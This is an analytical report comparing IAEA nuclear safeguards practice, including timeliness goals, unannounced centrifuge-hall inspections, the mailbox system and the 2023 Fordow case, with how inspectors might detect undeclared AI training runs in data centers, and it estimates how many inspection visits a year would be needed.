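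Even when inspectors meet the quantity goal, they can be left unsure whether plutonium is missing from a plant that handles it in bulk. Cochran considers a pilot plant that reprocesses 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The fuel contains about 1% plutonium, or 800 kg, and a typical accounting discrepancy is 0.5% to 1% of that, or 4 to 8 kg, which is up to one significant quantity. Some commercial plants are ten times larger, and Cochran estimates that a state with one could take a significant quantity in about a month without detection. More frequent visits would not help unless inspectors could also measure the material more accurately.

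### The criticism that an alarm would come too late

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), a research organisation in Washington, published the paper after a conference it held with King's College London. Cochran's main objection is to the goals themselves. Cochran accepts the IAEA's estimate of 7 to 10 days for metal and tests it against the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. By Cochran's reconstruction, Los Alamos made the last of that bomb's uranium components in nine days or less in 1945. Cochran finds it puzzling that the IAEA then allows a month for detection.

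If a state removes plutonium metal the day after an inspection and the next one is 30 days later, it could finish the components about three weeks before inspectors return. With plutonium oxide, it would finish 9 to 23 days before they return. For irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium, the goal matches the longest conversion time in the IAEA's range. A state that converted the material in the shortest time in that range would finish two months sooner than the goal for irradiated fuel and nine months sooner for low-enriched uranium.

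Cochran also argues that some of the conversion times are too long. A hidden enrichment plant could work much faster if it started with diverted reactor fuel instead of natural uranium. Enriching natural uranium to make one bomb's worth takes 5,422 units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Starting from 4% enriched fuel takes as few as 894 units if the operator leaves much of the uranium-235 behind. A plant that needed a year to make one bomb's worth from natural uranium could therefore make it from diverted fuel in about two months, which is shorter than the IAEA's minimum conversion time of three months.

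The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the environmental group for which Cochran worked, has also disputed the significant quantities. It estimates that a skilled designer could make a one-kiloton weapon with 1 kg of plutonium, so it proposed cutting the quantities for direct-use material to about an eighth of their current values. Smaller quantities might also take less time to process, and inspectors would need to measure more items to find them.

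More frequent visits would not fully answer Cochran's criticism. Even if an alarm came within the conversion time, IAEA staff would still have to write a report, the agency's Board of Governors would have to consider it, and the UN Security Council would have to act. Cochran thinks a few weeks is too short for that, let alone for diplomatic pressure to work. The paper therefore recommends that states without nuclear weapons not possess a significant quantity of unirradiated direct-use material, operate enrichment plants or carry out reprocessing on any scale.

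### The case for the longer goals

The IAEA's rules and the wider literature suggest several answers, though none is a direct reply to Cochran. One is that inspections can deter a state even if they would not stop it in time. A government that expects discovery within a month must be ready to face the consequences with perhaps one weapon's worth of material. The IAEA expects stronger detection to increase deterrence, but concedes that the effect is essentially impossible to quantify. Roberts adds that deterrence depends on what happens after detection. A state that believes it can ignore or outlast the penalties has little reason to fear even a prompt inspection.

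States also disagree about how much timeliness matters. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, reported that many member states were placing more emphasis on assurance that nothing had been diverted than on deterrence through early detection. Finding a loss a few weeks late matters much less for assurance than for deterrence. Heinonen similarly writes that the IAEA in practice gave more weight to the quantity goal than to timeliness when drawing its conclusions.

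A more concrete objection to frequent inspections is the inspector time they require. Cochran recommends setting each goal at the lower end of the conversion time, which would require weekly visits to the plutonium store in the example. At four person-days a visit, the yearly total would rise from 48 person-days to 208, more than four times the legal limit for a sealed store. The standard agreement also requires the IAEA to keep the number and intensity of routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. According to Roberts, the number of significant quantities under safeguards increased fivefold between 1987 and 2010, while inspection days stayed roughly constant.

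The remaining argument is that a whole weapons programme takes longer than the conversion time, because a state may also have to build a secret plant, learn to run it and design a weapon. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study that estimated it would take four to six months to build a small reprocessing plant in a hurry, and about another week to produce the first 10 kg of plutonium. If a state diverted spent fuel before it started building, quarterly inspections should reveal the loss before the plant was ready.

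But a careful state would build the plant first. The IAEA assumes this too in its 2001 glossary, which treats diversion as part of a planned sequence meant to avoid discovery until at least one bomb exists. The longer goals are therefore hard to justify for the adversary the IAEA describes. They are more reasonable for a state that has not finished its preparations, if someone has a good chance of noticing them.

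Past cases suggest hidden preparations have been the bigger weakness. Roberts examines Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya, all of which carried out illegal nuclear work while the IAEA appeared to be meeting its timeliness goals. The agency detected the violations itself only in North Korea. In Iraq, much of the work took place in buildings that its inspection agreement did not cover. Weekly instead of monthly visits to the declared stores would probably not have revealed it.

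### Longer goals for states with broader assurance

After the discovery of Iraq's programme, the IAEA looked for better ways to find undeclared activities. In 1997, its board approved a model for an additional protocol, an agreement under which a state gives the IAEA more information and access to more places. If a state has such a protocol in force and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared nuclear work, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999.

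The broader conclusion weakens the reason for short timeliness goals, because the standard conversion times assume that a state may already have a secret plant. If the IAEA has good evidence that no such plant exists, the state would probably have to build one before it could use diverted material. The 2001 glossary therefore allows longer goals for these states, although it does not specify how much longer. In the example of the two stores, the IAEA could then visit the plutonium store less often than once a month.

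The agency began to put this into practice in 2001 with individual plans, called state-level approaches, for countries that had received the broader conclusion. By 2014 it was using them in 53 states. The first plans still relied mainly on the standard criteria for each type of facility, with some requirements reduced. The IAEA has since moved toward analysing how each state could acquire weapons material. A state could, for example, take spent fuel from a declared reactor, reprocess it in a declared research facility and turn the plutonium into metal at an undeclared site. The IAEA sets an objective for detecting each step, ranks the objectives, and uses the ranking to help decide how often to inspect.

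The ranking depends on technical capability and on how close the material is to use in a weapon, not on a judgement about whether the state intends to build a bomb. States without the broader conclusion get much less flexibility. In 2014, the IAEA planned to prepare state-level approaches for them too, but to keep the standard criteria as the main basis for checking their declared facilities.

It is hard to tell from public figures how much these changes reduced inspections. Dividing the inspections in Heinonen's 2010 extracts by the number of power reactors evaluated gives these averages:

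| Group of states, 2010 | Inspections per evaluated power reactor |
|---|---|
| Broader conclusion, integrated safeguards in use | 3.9 |
| Broader conclusion, integrated safeguards not fully in use | 6.6 |
| Additional protocol, no broader conclusion | 7.2 |
| No additional protocol | 4.0 |

The first three rows fit the idea that broader assurance leads to fewer visits, but the last does not. The groups may have had different kinds of reactors and fuel, and the last two groups had only six and eight evaluated reactors. Under integrated safeguards, the average had fallen further to 3.4 by 2015.

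Roberts worries that a state could accept an additional protocol, earn a lighter inspection schedule and then divert material. The risk depends on whether the IAEA would notice new undeclared work soon enough to withdraw the lighter schedule. The shift also makes the agency's performance harder for outsiders to judge. Anyone can compare a one-month goal with a conversion time of 7 to 10 days, as Cochran did, but state-level approaches are internal documents. Heinonen points out that the results no longer appear in the annual report.

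## What counts as detection in time for an AI training run

Conversion time is the time a state needs to turn nuclear material into finished bomb components. The closest equivalent for a data center would be the time from the arrival of the first undeclared accelerator to the completion of the model. In the 60-day example, that is 50 days, with 21 for installation and 29 for training.

Inspectors could aim to raise the alarm before the training run crosses the agreement's compute threshold, before the model is finished, or, less ambitiously, before the model gives its owner a decisive advantage.

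| The alarm must come before | Latest useful alarm in the 60-day example |
|---|---|
| The run reaches 10^24 FLOP | Day 22, seven hours after training starts |
| The run reaches 10^25 FLOP | Day 24 |
| Training ends | Day 50 |
| The model gives a decisive advantage | Depends on the rival, and may be months after the last chip has left |

### Before the run crosses the threshold

Proposed thresholds differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which limit training. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, another proposal bans them above 10^25, and the other two ban them above 10^27. The run in the example stops at 10^26, so its size alone would not make it illegal under the two proposals with the 10^27 threshold, though it would need a licence.

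With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have seven hours from the start of training, which is too short for any realistic schedule of visits. In practice, they would have to notice the hardware during the three weeks of installation. The two proposals with the highest thresholds make this easier because they also cap computing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second. If the lower cap applies to peak speed, the first 10,000 undeclared chips would break it on the third day of installation, long before training started.

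Sensors might also detect the run on its first day. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a detector based on a facility's power draw recognised training in at least three quarters of five-minute windows under most of the concealment strategies tested.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets a later deadline. It aims to catch a forbidden run within a set number of days after the run ends, 30 in its worked figures. In the example, that would be day 80, almost three weeks after the last chip left. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. To catch a run before it crosses the limit, Shavit suggests that inspectors search for runs a fraction of the size of the limit and sample chips on a rolling basis. They would have to examine more chips, because a smaller run leaves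 evidence on fewer of them.

Narrowly missing this deadline may not matter much. Shavit designs the system to catch runs of at least twice the limit, partly because a model's performance improves at best logarithmically with compute. A run slightly over the limit therefore produces a model only slightly better than a legal one.

### Before training ends

An alarm during the last ten days of the example would detect the hardware being removed. It could prove a violation, but the model would already exist. To stop the run, inspectors must detect it within the first 50 days of the exposure window, or sooner if governments need time to act. If it takes a week to get the cluster switched off, the alarm must come by day 43.

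Even then, the owner keeps what the cluster has produced, because developers save copies of a model throughout training. A shutdown on day 45 would leave a model trained with 83% of the planned compute, about a quarter of a doubling short of the full run. A shutdown on day 30 would leave one trained with 31%, which is 1.7 doublings short. An alarm in the first days is therefore much more useful than one in the last week, although both meet the deadline.

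### Why AI has no fixed conversion time

The IAEA can publish conversion times because it can estimate how long each processing step takes. The length of a training run, however, depends on how many chips the owner can gather. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29 days on 100,000 of the example's chips, about ten days on 300,000 and three days on a million. At the example's installation pace, an owner starting with an empty hall would need at least about 49 days after the first delivery to finish the run, however many chips were available. That minimum would be shorter if crews worked faster, and it would not apply if the chips were already in place.

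Inspectors could calculate a conversion time for AI only if they had an upper limit on the number of chips an owner could move. Existing estimates are rough. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. Its Plan A is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and open their data centers to each other's auditors. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the group estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips, three times as many as the example requires.

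The limit on extra chips can be tighter for a single site than for a country. For example, a hall with 20 MW of spare power cannot run 300,000 extra H100s. Inspectors could therefore calculate a conversion time for each site from its spare capacity and declared chips, and use the national estimate only where a site has room for more hardware than its owner could plausibly obtain.

Unlike nuclear material, a trained model can also be copied. A state that diverts 8 kg of plutonium has to keep it somewhere, and inspectors who find it can account for it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single disk. Shavit points out that the owner could copy it undetectably and run it on consumer graphics cards, without the fast connections that training requires. Confiscating the accelerators afterwards would hinder the next training run but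 would not recover the model.

A late alarm still has some value. Serving a model to millions of users, or running many copies of it at once, takes many chips, so if inspectors can monitor most large data centers, they may be able to limit how widely an owner uses a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues design their verification methods to cover large-scale deployment as well as training. Inspectors would be much less likely to stop a small group from using the model for something that needs few copies, such as finding weaknesses in software.

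Better algorithms also make any conversion time outdated, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from year to year. If a model that needed 10^26 FLOP came to need only 10^25, the shortest exposure window at the example's pace would fall from 60 days to 19. An inspection schedule designed for the larger run could then miss the smaller one. Governments could lower the threshold to keep up, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends, but inspectors would also have to update their timing. Scher and colleagues also propose restricting research into better algorithms, which would slow the change if governments could enforce the restriction.

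Lowering the threshold solves only part of the problem. Scher and Thiergart expect much of the danger to come from further training or use of existing models rather than from large initial runs. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training, which a declared site of 10,000 chips would reach in about seven hours at the example's speed.

### How long a rival has to respond

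The last deadline in the table depends on what the other country can do after an alarm. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economics paper from Texas A&M University, models two countries that pause AI development while one is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to find out and restart its own programme before the follower catches up:

D + ℓ < T.

Here D is the detection delay, ℓ is the implementation delay (the time the leader needs to restart), and T is the follower's catch-up time. If the pause is due to end before the leader would respond, the remaining length of the pause replaces D + ℓ.

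At the start of the pause, the catch-up time T is 12 months, twice the follower's initial lag. The follower gets 81% of its early progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and this contribution shrinks as the gap closes. But in the model, both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more compute, so T falls to 8.61 months one year into the pause and 5.74 months two years in, even though neither country's AI has improved.

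A fixed detection standard can therefore become too slow. In Gan's example, a secret advance begins a year into the pause. Detection ten months later would meet a one-year standard, but by then the follower would have been ahead of the leader for more than a month. After two years, T is about 175 days, slightly less than the 184 days between the March and September inspections in the earlier example.

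T describes a whole research programme, so it does not directly give a deadline for detecting one training run. But if the 60-day run were the first step in such a programme at the start of a pause, evidence found months after the chips had left could still be useful. Although the leader could not undo the run, it could restart development before losing its lead.

### Deterrence and assured detection

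Gan also asks how much monitoring would make a secret advance unattractive. Monitoring intensity, m, is the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce if a country were cheating. The response window, w, is the catch-up time minus the implementation delay. The chance of detection within the window is 1 − e^(−mw), and the least monitoring that deters is

m = ξ/w,

where ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat. In the baseline, each country receives a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from an open race, which is what follows if the other country detects the cheating in time. These payoffs give ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

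With a 12-month window, m is 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average, which gives about a 32% chance of detection in time. That is enough to deter cheating, because a country that cheats gets a payoff of 1.0 if it is detected in time and 3.2 if it isn't. Its expected payoff is therefore 2.5, the same as for cooperating. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time.

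Governments that fear a single violation could be catastrophic would probably want better odds. Under Gan's formula, m must be at least ln(1/β)/w to keep the chance of a successful breakout at or below β. The last column below applies this formula with β = 10% and no implementation delay.

| Secret advance begins | Response window | Findings a month to deter | Findings a month for 90% detection |
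|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12 months | 0.032 | 0.19 |
| After one year | 8.61 months | 0.044 | 0.27 |
| After two years | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.40 |

Assured detection takes six times as much monitoring as deterrence. In Gan's baseline, monitoring that produces more than 0.056 findings a month costs the countries more than they gain from cooperating. Their gains cover the cost of deterrence until month 18.9 of the pause, but never the cost of 90% detection. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. With a two-month implementation delay, cooperation ends earlier, at month 10.9.

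The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, yet the results are sensitive to them. When Gan replaces the baseline risks with the much higher ones in the underlying scenario, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than restart, so its threat to respond is not credible. The model also assumes that every finding is true and public, whereas real inspectors would have to deal with false alarms.

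Whether a breakout is decisive also depends on which milestone counts. Gan treats the leader as having lost its position if the follower overtakes it during the pause. Yet in the same calibration, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, so the breakout would not be decisive if only that final milestone counted. The danger is greater between closely matched countries. A follower with as much compute as the leader but the same six-month lag needs only 4.4 months to draw level, and the monitoring required to deter it rises about 2.7-fold.

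### The objection to counting and capping

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole approach in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy. They argue that "count-and-cap" verification treats AI as a class of weapons when it is a general-purpose technology. The same model can draft a legal brief, write a phishing campaign and help design proteins with "no inspectable change in inventory". They conclude that inspections and ceilings cannot work for computing time, model weights or engineering talent. They say that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the section containing this argument, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them.

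Supporters of compute-based verification accept much of the premise. Shavit acknowledges that training a beneficial model and training a harmful one require the same hardware, and therefore wants inspectors to examine records of what the chips did. Baker and colleagues propose using security features in chips, external sensors, network monitoring, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence to verify which models, data and code an owner used. Scher and colleagues add that frontier training still needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which governments can track. None of these methods requires classifying every use of a finished model.

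The reply is stronger in principle than in practice. Baker and colleagues concede that owners could probably circumvent the technical methods until research makes substantial progress, and that it is hard to write technical rules that achieve a policy's purpose. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that verifying rules on data-center AI could become possible within a few years, given serious effort. The objection applies to declared chips that temporarily switch from serving users to training, since the inventory stays the same. It applies less well to extra accelerators, which change the inventory while they are on site.

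Dodge and Hochberg argue that the United States should instead deny chips and manufacturing tools to its rivals. That policy also depends on knowing where chips go, and they describe current enforcement as leaky. Their political argument is harder to answer. They point out that other governments knew about Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act. In Gan's condition, that lack of will is an implementation delay too long for faster detection to offset.

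## How unannounced nuclear inspections catch changes between visits

A gas centrifuge plant is the nuclear facility most like a temporarily expanded data center, because an operator can rearrange it, misuse it and then restore it. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas and draws off a stream with only slightly more uranium-235, so operators pipe many centrifuges together into a cascade, where each stage feeds the next. Plants that make reactor fuel typically stop at about 5% uranium-235. If an operator reconnected the cascades so that one enriched the product of another, the same machines could produce highly enriched uranium. The operator could then restore the original piping before the next inspection.

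In *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (2010), Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues consider making highly enriched uranium the most worrying way to misuse a plant declared for reactor fuel, because that uranium can be used in nuclear weapons without further enrichment. An operator could also divert declared uranium, or run undeclared uranium through the plant.

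### Surprise visits to cascade halls

Inspectors must see a centrifuge plant's pipes to notice that someone has moved them, but centrifuge designs are closely guarded. In November 1980, six holders of centrifuge technology set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the inspectorates of the IAEA and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) describes their problem as making inspections credible while protecting sensitive information and limiting the burden on operators.

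The project concluded on 4 February 1983, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards*. It chose limited-frequency unannounced access, under which inspectors may enter the cascade halls a limited number of times a year, on dates the operator does not know, and do the rest of their work outside the halls. The approach was to apply equally to all technology holders, so none would have to reveal more than its competitors.

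The IAEA uses this kind of access at plants with a declared enrichment level of 5% or less. It is meant to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of uranium in time, including uranium that the operator has enriched beyond the declared level. The IAEA's glossary gives no standard number of visits a year, because the frequency depends on the plant's design and operation. The usual figure is two hours between the inspectors' request and their entry into the cascade hall. Staff can prepare a little in that time, but they probably can't rebuild a cascade.

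The glossary lists several checks that inspectors can make in the hall. Most of them work only while a change is in place.

| Check | What inspectors can learn | Could it reveal a change that the operator has undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the equipment | Whether the pipes match the declaration | No |
| Measuring radiation | How enriched the uranium in the equipment is | Probably not |
| Sampling the uranium | The exact enrichment of that material | Only if some of the material remains |
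| Examining seals | Whether someone has opened a sealed fitting | Yes, if the change required breaking a seal |
| Taking environmental samples | What kinds of uranium have left particles in the hall | Often |

Boyer and colleagues conclude that unannounced visits can catch the production of highly enriched uranium only if the operator needs about 20 to 30 days to make a significant quantity, which is likely only at small plants. Larger plants may need far less time. Cochran estimates that producing enough for one bomb takes 5,422 units of separative work. The smallest plant that Boyer and colleagues model performs 500,000 units a year, so it could do that much work in four days if the operator devoted the whole plant to the task. For large plants, they recommend instruments that run without an inspector present, along with four to seven unannounced visits a year, partly to check the instruments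 for tampering.

By that standard, unannounced visits could catch the 60-day expansion of a data center. They would be less reliable at catching a run of 10^25 FLOP, which takes only 19 days at the same pace.

### Undeclared uranium and the mailbox

Boyer and colleagues point out that the Hexapartite approach did not address an operator who brings in undeclared uranium, enriches it and sends the product to a secret plant or cascade for further enrichment. The accounts for the declared uranium would still balance. This is even closer to the data-center problem than re-piping is, because an operator could also bring in undeclared accelerators, use them and remove them without changing the declared inventory. An extra delivery could be hard to spot at a busy plant; the largest in the study receives about 40 cylinders of uranium a week.

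The IAEA responded by adding random inspections and a system called the mailbox. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) describes the system and notes that fuel fabrication plants and similar facilities had already used it for two decades. Each day, the operator enters the plant's status into a secure, tamper-resistant computer. The operator also agrees to keep incoming and outgoing material on site for a set time. When inspectors arrive, they compare the entries with what they find.

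The operator has to make each mailbox entry before knowing whether inspectors will come to check it. Without a mailbox, a dishonest operator could process an undeclared cylinder and add it to the records only if inspectors appeared. Entering the cylinder in the mailbox discloses it, and if the operator leaves it out, any inspector who finds it has proof of a false record. Cylinders also have to stay on site for a holding period, because inspectors could not check an entry for a cylinder that left an hour after it arrived.

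The IAEA built short-notice random inspections around the mailbox at fuel fabrication plants, which turn enriched uranium into reactor fuel. Inspectors choose the date at random and give less notice than the standard agreement normally requires. They use these visits to cover all transfers of nuclear material within a country.

Inspectors can cover every transfer without examining every item. Suppose a plant receives ten cylinders a week and holds each for a week. Inspectors who visit in six randomly chosen weeks can check 60 of the year's 520 cylinders. The operator cannot predict which 60 they will check, so the inspectors can draw a statistical conclusion about all 520.

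The same visits can detect borrowing, in which operators move items from one declared site to another so that inspectors count them twice. The IAEA can also counter borrowing with simultaneous inspections, visiting two or more sites at once or within a short period. At fuel fabrication plants, short-notice random inspections can replace simultaneous ones. Each plant has already recorded what it holds when inspectors arrive, so a plant that has lent material cannot adjust its records to explain the shortage.

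A data-center version of the mailbox could require the owner to enter the number of accelerators on site each day, along with every delivery and departure. An owner hiding extra hardware would leave it out, so the mailbox would not prevent a temporary expansion. But inspectors who found the hardware could rule out late paperwork as the explanation.

The owner could also record which jobs the chips are running. This would help inspectors catch declared chips that the owner had switched from serving users to training, but inspectors would still need an independent way to check what the chips were doing.

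### Notice periods and legal limits

Unannounced inspections are the exception under the standard safeguards agreement, which appears in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, and a week's notice for most other facilities. An enrichment plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel would therefore normally have a week to prepare. Inspectors must also give a week's notice before verifying a facility's design.

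Such notice would be far too long for many data centers. In the 60-day example, crews remove 10,000 accelerators a day.

| Notice | Accelerators that crews could remove before inspectors entered |
|---|---|
| One week | 70,000 |
| 24 hours | 10,000 |
| Two hours | about 800 |

In the earlier example of a site inspected in March and September, an owner given a week's notice could remove all 20,000 undeclared accelerators. An owner with 100,000 undeclared accelerators would still have 30,000 on site when inspectors arrived. With two hours' notice, inspectors would catch either expansion, but they might miss a change in how declared chips are used, which an owner could presumably reverse in minutes.

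The agreement allows the IAEA to make some of its routine inspections without notice, as a supplementary measure based on random sampling. Inspectors must consider the operator's schedule and try to limit disruption when they plan these visits. Where practicable, the IAEA must also tell the state the general periods when it expects to make announced and unannounced inspections. A government told to expect visits in spring learns little about the exact day, but it may infer that inspections are less likely in autumn.

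Other rules reduce surprise. The state can reject proposed inspectors and can send escorts with those it accepts, as long as the escorts do not delay them. On routine inspections, inspectors may enter only the "strategic points" agreed for that facility, which helps explain why the cascade halls needed a separate arrangement.

The legal limit on inspection time is less of an obstacle. The formula in the NPT Briefing Book allows about 190 person-days of inspection a year for the smallest plant that Boyer and colleagues model, if the plant's annual throughput exceeds its inventory. That would be enough for 47 two-day visits by two inspectors.

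The Additional Protocol gives inspectors complementary access, which lets them visit places outside the agreed strategic points. States with a protocol must also describe every building on each nuclear site and provide a map. The IAEA normally gives 24 hours' notice of complementary access, or two hours if inspectors are already on site for another inspection. A similar right for AI could let inspectors check a neighbouring warehouse for accelerators that an owner had just removed from a data center.

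However, inspectors have to use complementary access selectively, to make sure that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity, rather than as a regular programme of surprise visits. The protocol bars the IAEA from "mechanistically or systematically" checking a state's declarations, as quoted in *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, a training course from PNNL, a US national laboratory.

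### The Fordow inspection of January 2023

The IAEA found an undeclared change to cascades at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant in Iran, during an unannounced inspection. Iran had openly declared that it would enrich uranium to 60% there, rather than claiming to stay below 5% as a fuel plant would. In November 2022, it told the IAEA that it would connect two cascades of 166 centrifuges each to do this. Inspectors confirmed the arrangement on 22 November. One of the cascades had modified pipework that made it easier to reconfigure. Three days later, the agency told Iran that it would inspect the plant more often and more thoroughly.

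| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 January | Inspectors make an unannounced visit. According to Iran, it changes the connection later that day |
| 21 January | Another unannounced visit reveals the change |
| 22 January | Inspectors take environmental samples during a separate monthly inspection |
| 20 February | Iran offers an explanation for highly enriched particles in the samples |
| 30 March | The IAEA tells Iran that it has no further questions about the particles at that stage |

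On 21 January, inspectors found that the cascades were still enriching uranium from 5% to 60%, but were connected in a way "substantially different" from the declared arrangement, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (1 February 2023). The cascade with the modified pipework was now making the final product, which the other cascade had made before. The agency told Iran that failing to declare the change in advance was inconsistent with its safeguards agreement.

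The samples contained particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, well above the declared level, according to a longer IAEA report with the same title (2023), issued on 28 February. The particles showed that some uranium had reached that level, but not when. Iran wrote that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred when it began producing 60% uranium in November 2022, or while it was replacing a cylinder of feed. If the particles came from the start of production in November, they were older than the undeclared connection.

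Inspectors also needed to know whether Iran had collected a useful amount of the more highly enriched uranium. On 26 February, they sampled the cylinder that had been receiving the plant's 60% product since November and found its contents still enriched to no more than 60%. After several meetings and a review of Iran's operating data, the agency judged that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation. In May, the IAEA (2023) reported no sign that Iran had accumulated uranium above 60% at Fordow, but it could not confirm that nothing had been diverted until it finished evaluating the annual inventory. The Institute for Science and International Security (2023), a research organisation in Washington, criticised the agency for accepting the explanation without publishing details of its findings.

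The agency presented the case as evidence that it could detect changes at Iranian facilities in time. The case is good evidence that inspectors can recognise an altered cascade, and they found this one within five days. The unannounced visits, which could take place within two hours of notification, relied on Iran's standard agreement because Iran was not applying the Additional Protocol at the time. Iran had also given inspectors long-term visas and easier access to working space near nuclear sites, so they did not have to arrange a new trip for every visit.

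Fordow is weaker evidence that inspectors can catch a temporary change, because Iran was still using the new connection on 28 February. If inspectors could see the same pipework at the monthly visit on 22 January, the surprise visit revealed the change only one day earlier than the monthly visit would have. If Iran had restored the declared connection after four days, inspectors would probably have missed the change on both visits. The environmental samples might still have contained unusual particles, but those would not necessarily have proved a change in the piping.

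An operator might feel safest just after an unannounced visit. Inspectors can prevent this by choosing dates so that a visit today does not make one tomorrow any less likely. They would also have to avoid announcing visiting periods so narrow that the operator could plan around them.

### Particles that outlast a change

Environmental sampling works because handling uranium releases tiny particles that settle on surfaces. Inspectors wipe up the dust, and laboratories measure the proportions of uranium isotopes in it to distinguish natural from enriched uranium, even if the equipment has gone. The results take time, but the IAEA had analysed the Fordow samples and received Iran's explanation within 29 days.

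Nuclear material can leave traces that last for months, as inspectors found at another site in Iran. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), satellite images showed people scraping and landscaping the ground at Turquzabad, an undeclared storage site, from November 2018. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and still found particles of natural, low-enriched and slightly depleted uranium. The agency concluded that containers at the site had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both.

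The interval was much longer at Varamin, where the IAEA believes Iran processed uranium between 1999 and 2003. Workers demolished most of the buildings in 2004. When inspectors took samples in August 2020, they found particles consistent with uranium conversion, about 17 years after the work had ended.

In both cases, inspectors reached the site through complementary access under the Additional Protocol, which Iran was still applying. They first needed information that led them there, which at Turquzabad included open-source reports from September 2018. Inspectors also could not learn everything they needed from particles. In March 2023, four years after sampling Turquzabad, the IAEA still did not know where the missing material or equipment had gone.

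Even so, the chance that inspectors would find such evidence could discourage an operator from making a temporary change. Boyer and colleagues argue that completely effective and timely environmental sampling would deter the operator of a fuel plant from producing highly enriched uranium. Even if the operator finished the work and restored the piping between visits, it could not be sure it had removed every uranium particle.

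Accelerators leave no comparable trace in the building that a laboratory could later collect and match to a particular model. Inspectors who arrived after the hardware was removed might notice unused cabling or find that the site had used more electricity than its declared chips could explain. Such evidence could justify further questions, but it would not establish what the missing chips had computed. Records stored on the chips could be a closer substitute for particles, but only if inspectors could find the chips.

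## How many visits a year AI inspectors would need

How often inspectors must visit to catch a temporary expansion in progress depends mainly on how long the added chips stay on site and whether the owner can predict the inspection dates.

### Visits on known dates

Suppose inspectors visit every I days and the owner knows the dates. An owner who starts a temporary change the day after a visit can complete it without an inspector seeing it, as long as it takes less than I days. With four evenly spaced visits a year, I is about 91 days, so the owner could complete the 60-day expansion about a month before the next visit.

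A change that lasts longer than the interval between visits must overlap a visit. Seven evenly spaced visits a year, about 52 days apart, would always catch the 60-day expansion. Eight visits, about 46 days apart, would always catch it before training ends on day 50.

In effect, a known schedule limits how much training an owner can hide between two visits. The table uses the earlier formula for the shortest window, with the same chips, installation rate and removal rate.

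| Evenly spaced visits a year | Days between visits | Largest run that fits between two visits (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 183 | 9 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 91 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 7 | 52 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 12 | 30 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 52 | 7 | 1 × 10^24 |

The limit falls with the square of the number of visits, because a shorter interval leaves less time both to move chips and to train on them. The run in the top row would need about 290,000 extra accelerators, which few sites could power.

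These limits depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. Chips four times as fast would raise all of them fourfold. Seven visits a year would always catch the expansion if crews worked at the speed inspectors expected, but would never catch it if they worked slightly faster and finished in 51 days. The limit also applies to each interval separately, so an owner could save the partly trained model and continue the same run after the next visit.

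### Visits on unpredictable dates

Now suppose that the owner cannot predict the dates and that the chance of a visit is the same every day. Call this chance λ. The chance of no visit in W days is (1 − λ)^W, which is close to e^(−λW) when λ is small. The chance of at least one visit during the window is therefore

P = 1 − e^(−λW).

Solving for λ and multiplying by 365 gives the average number of visits a year:

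visits a year = 365 × ln(1/(1 − P)) / W.

| Exposure window | Visits a year for a 50% chance | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 18 | 60 | 120 |
| 30 days | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 60 days | 4 | 14 | 28 |
| 90 days | 3 | 9 | 19 |

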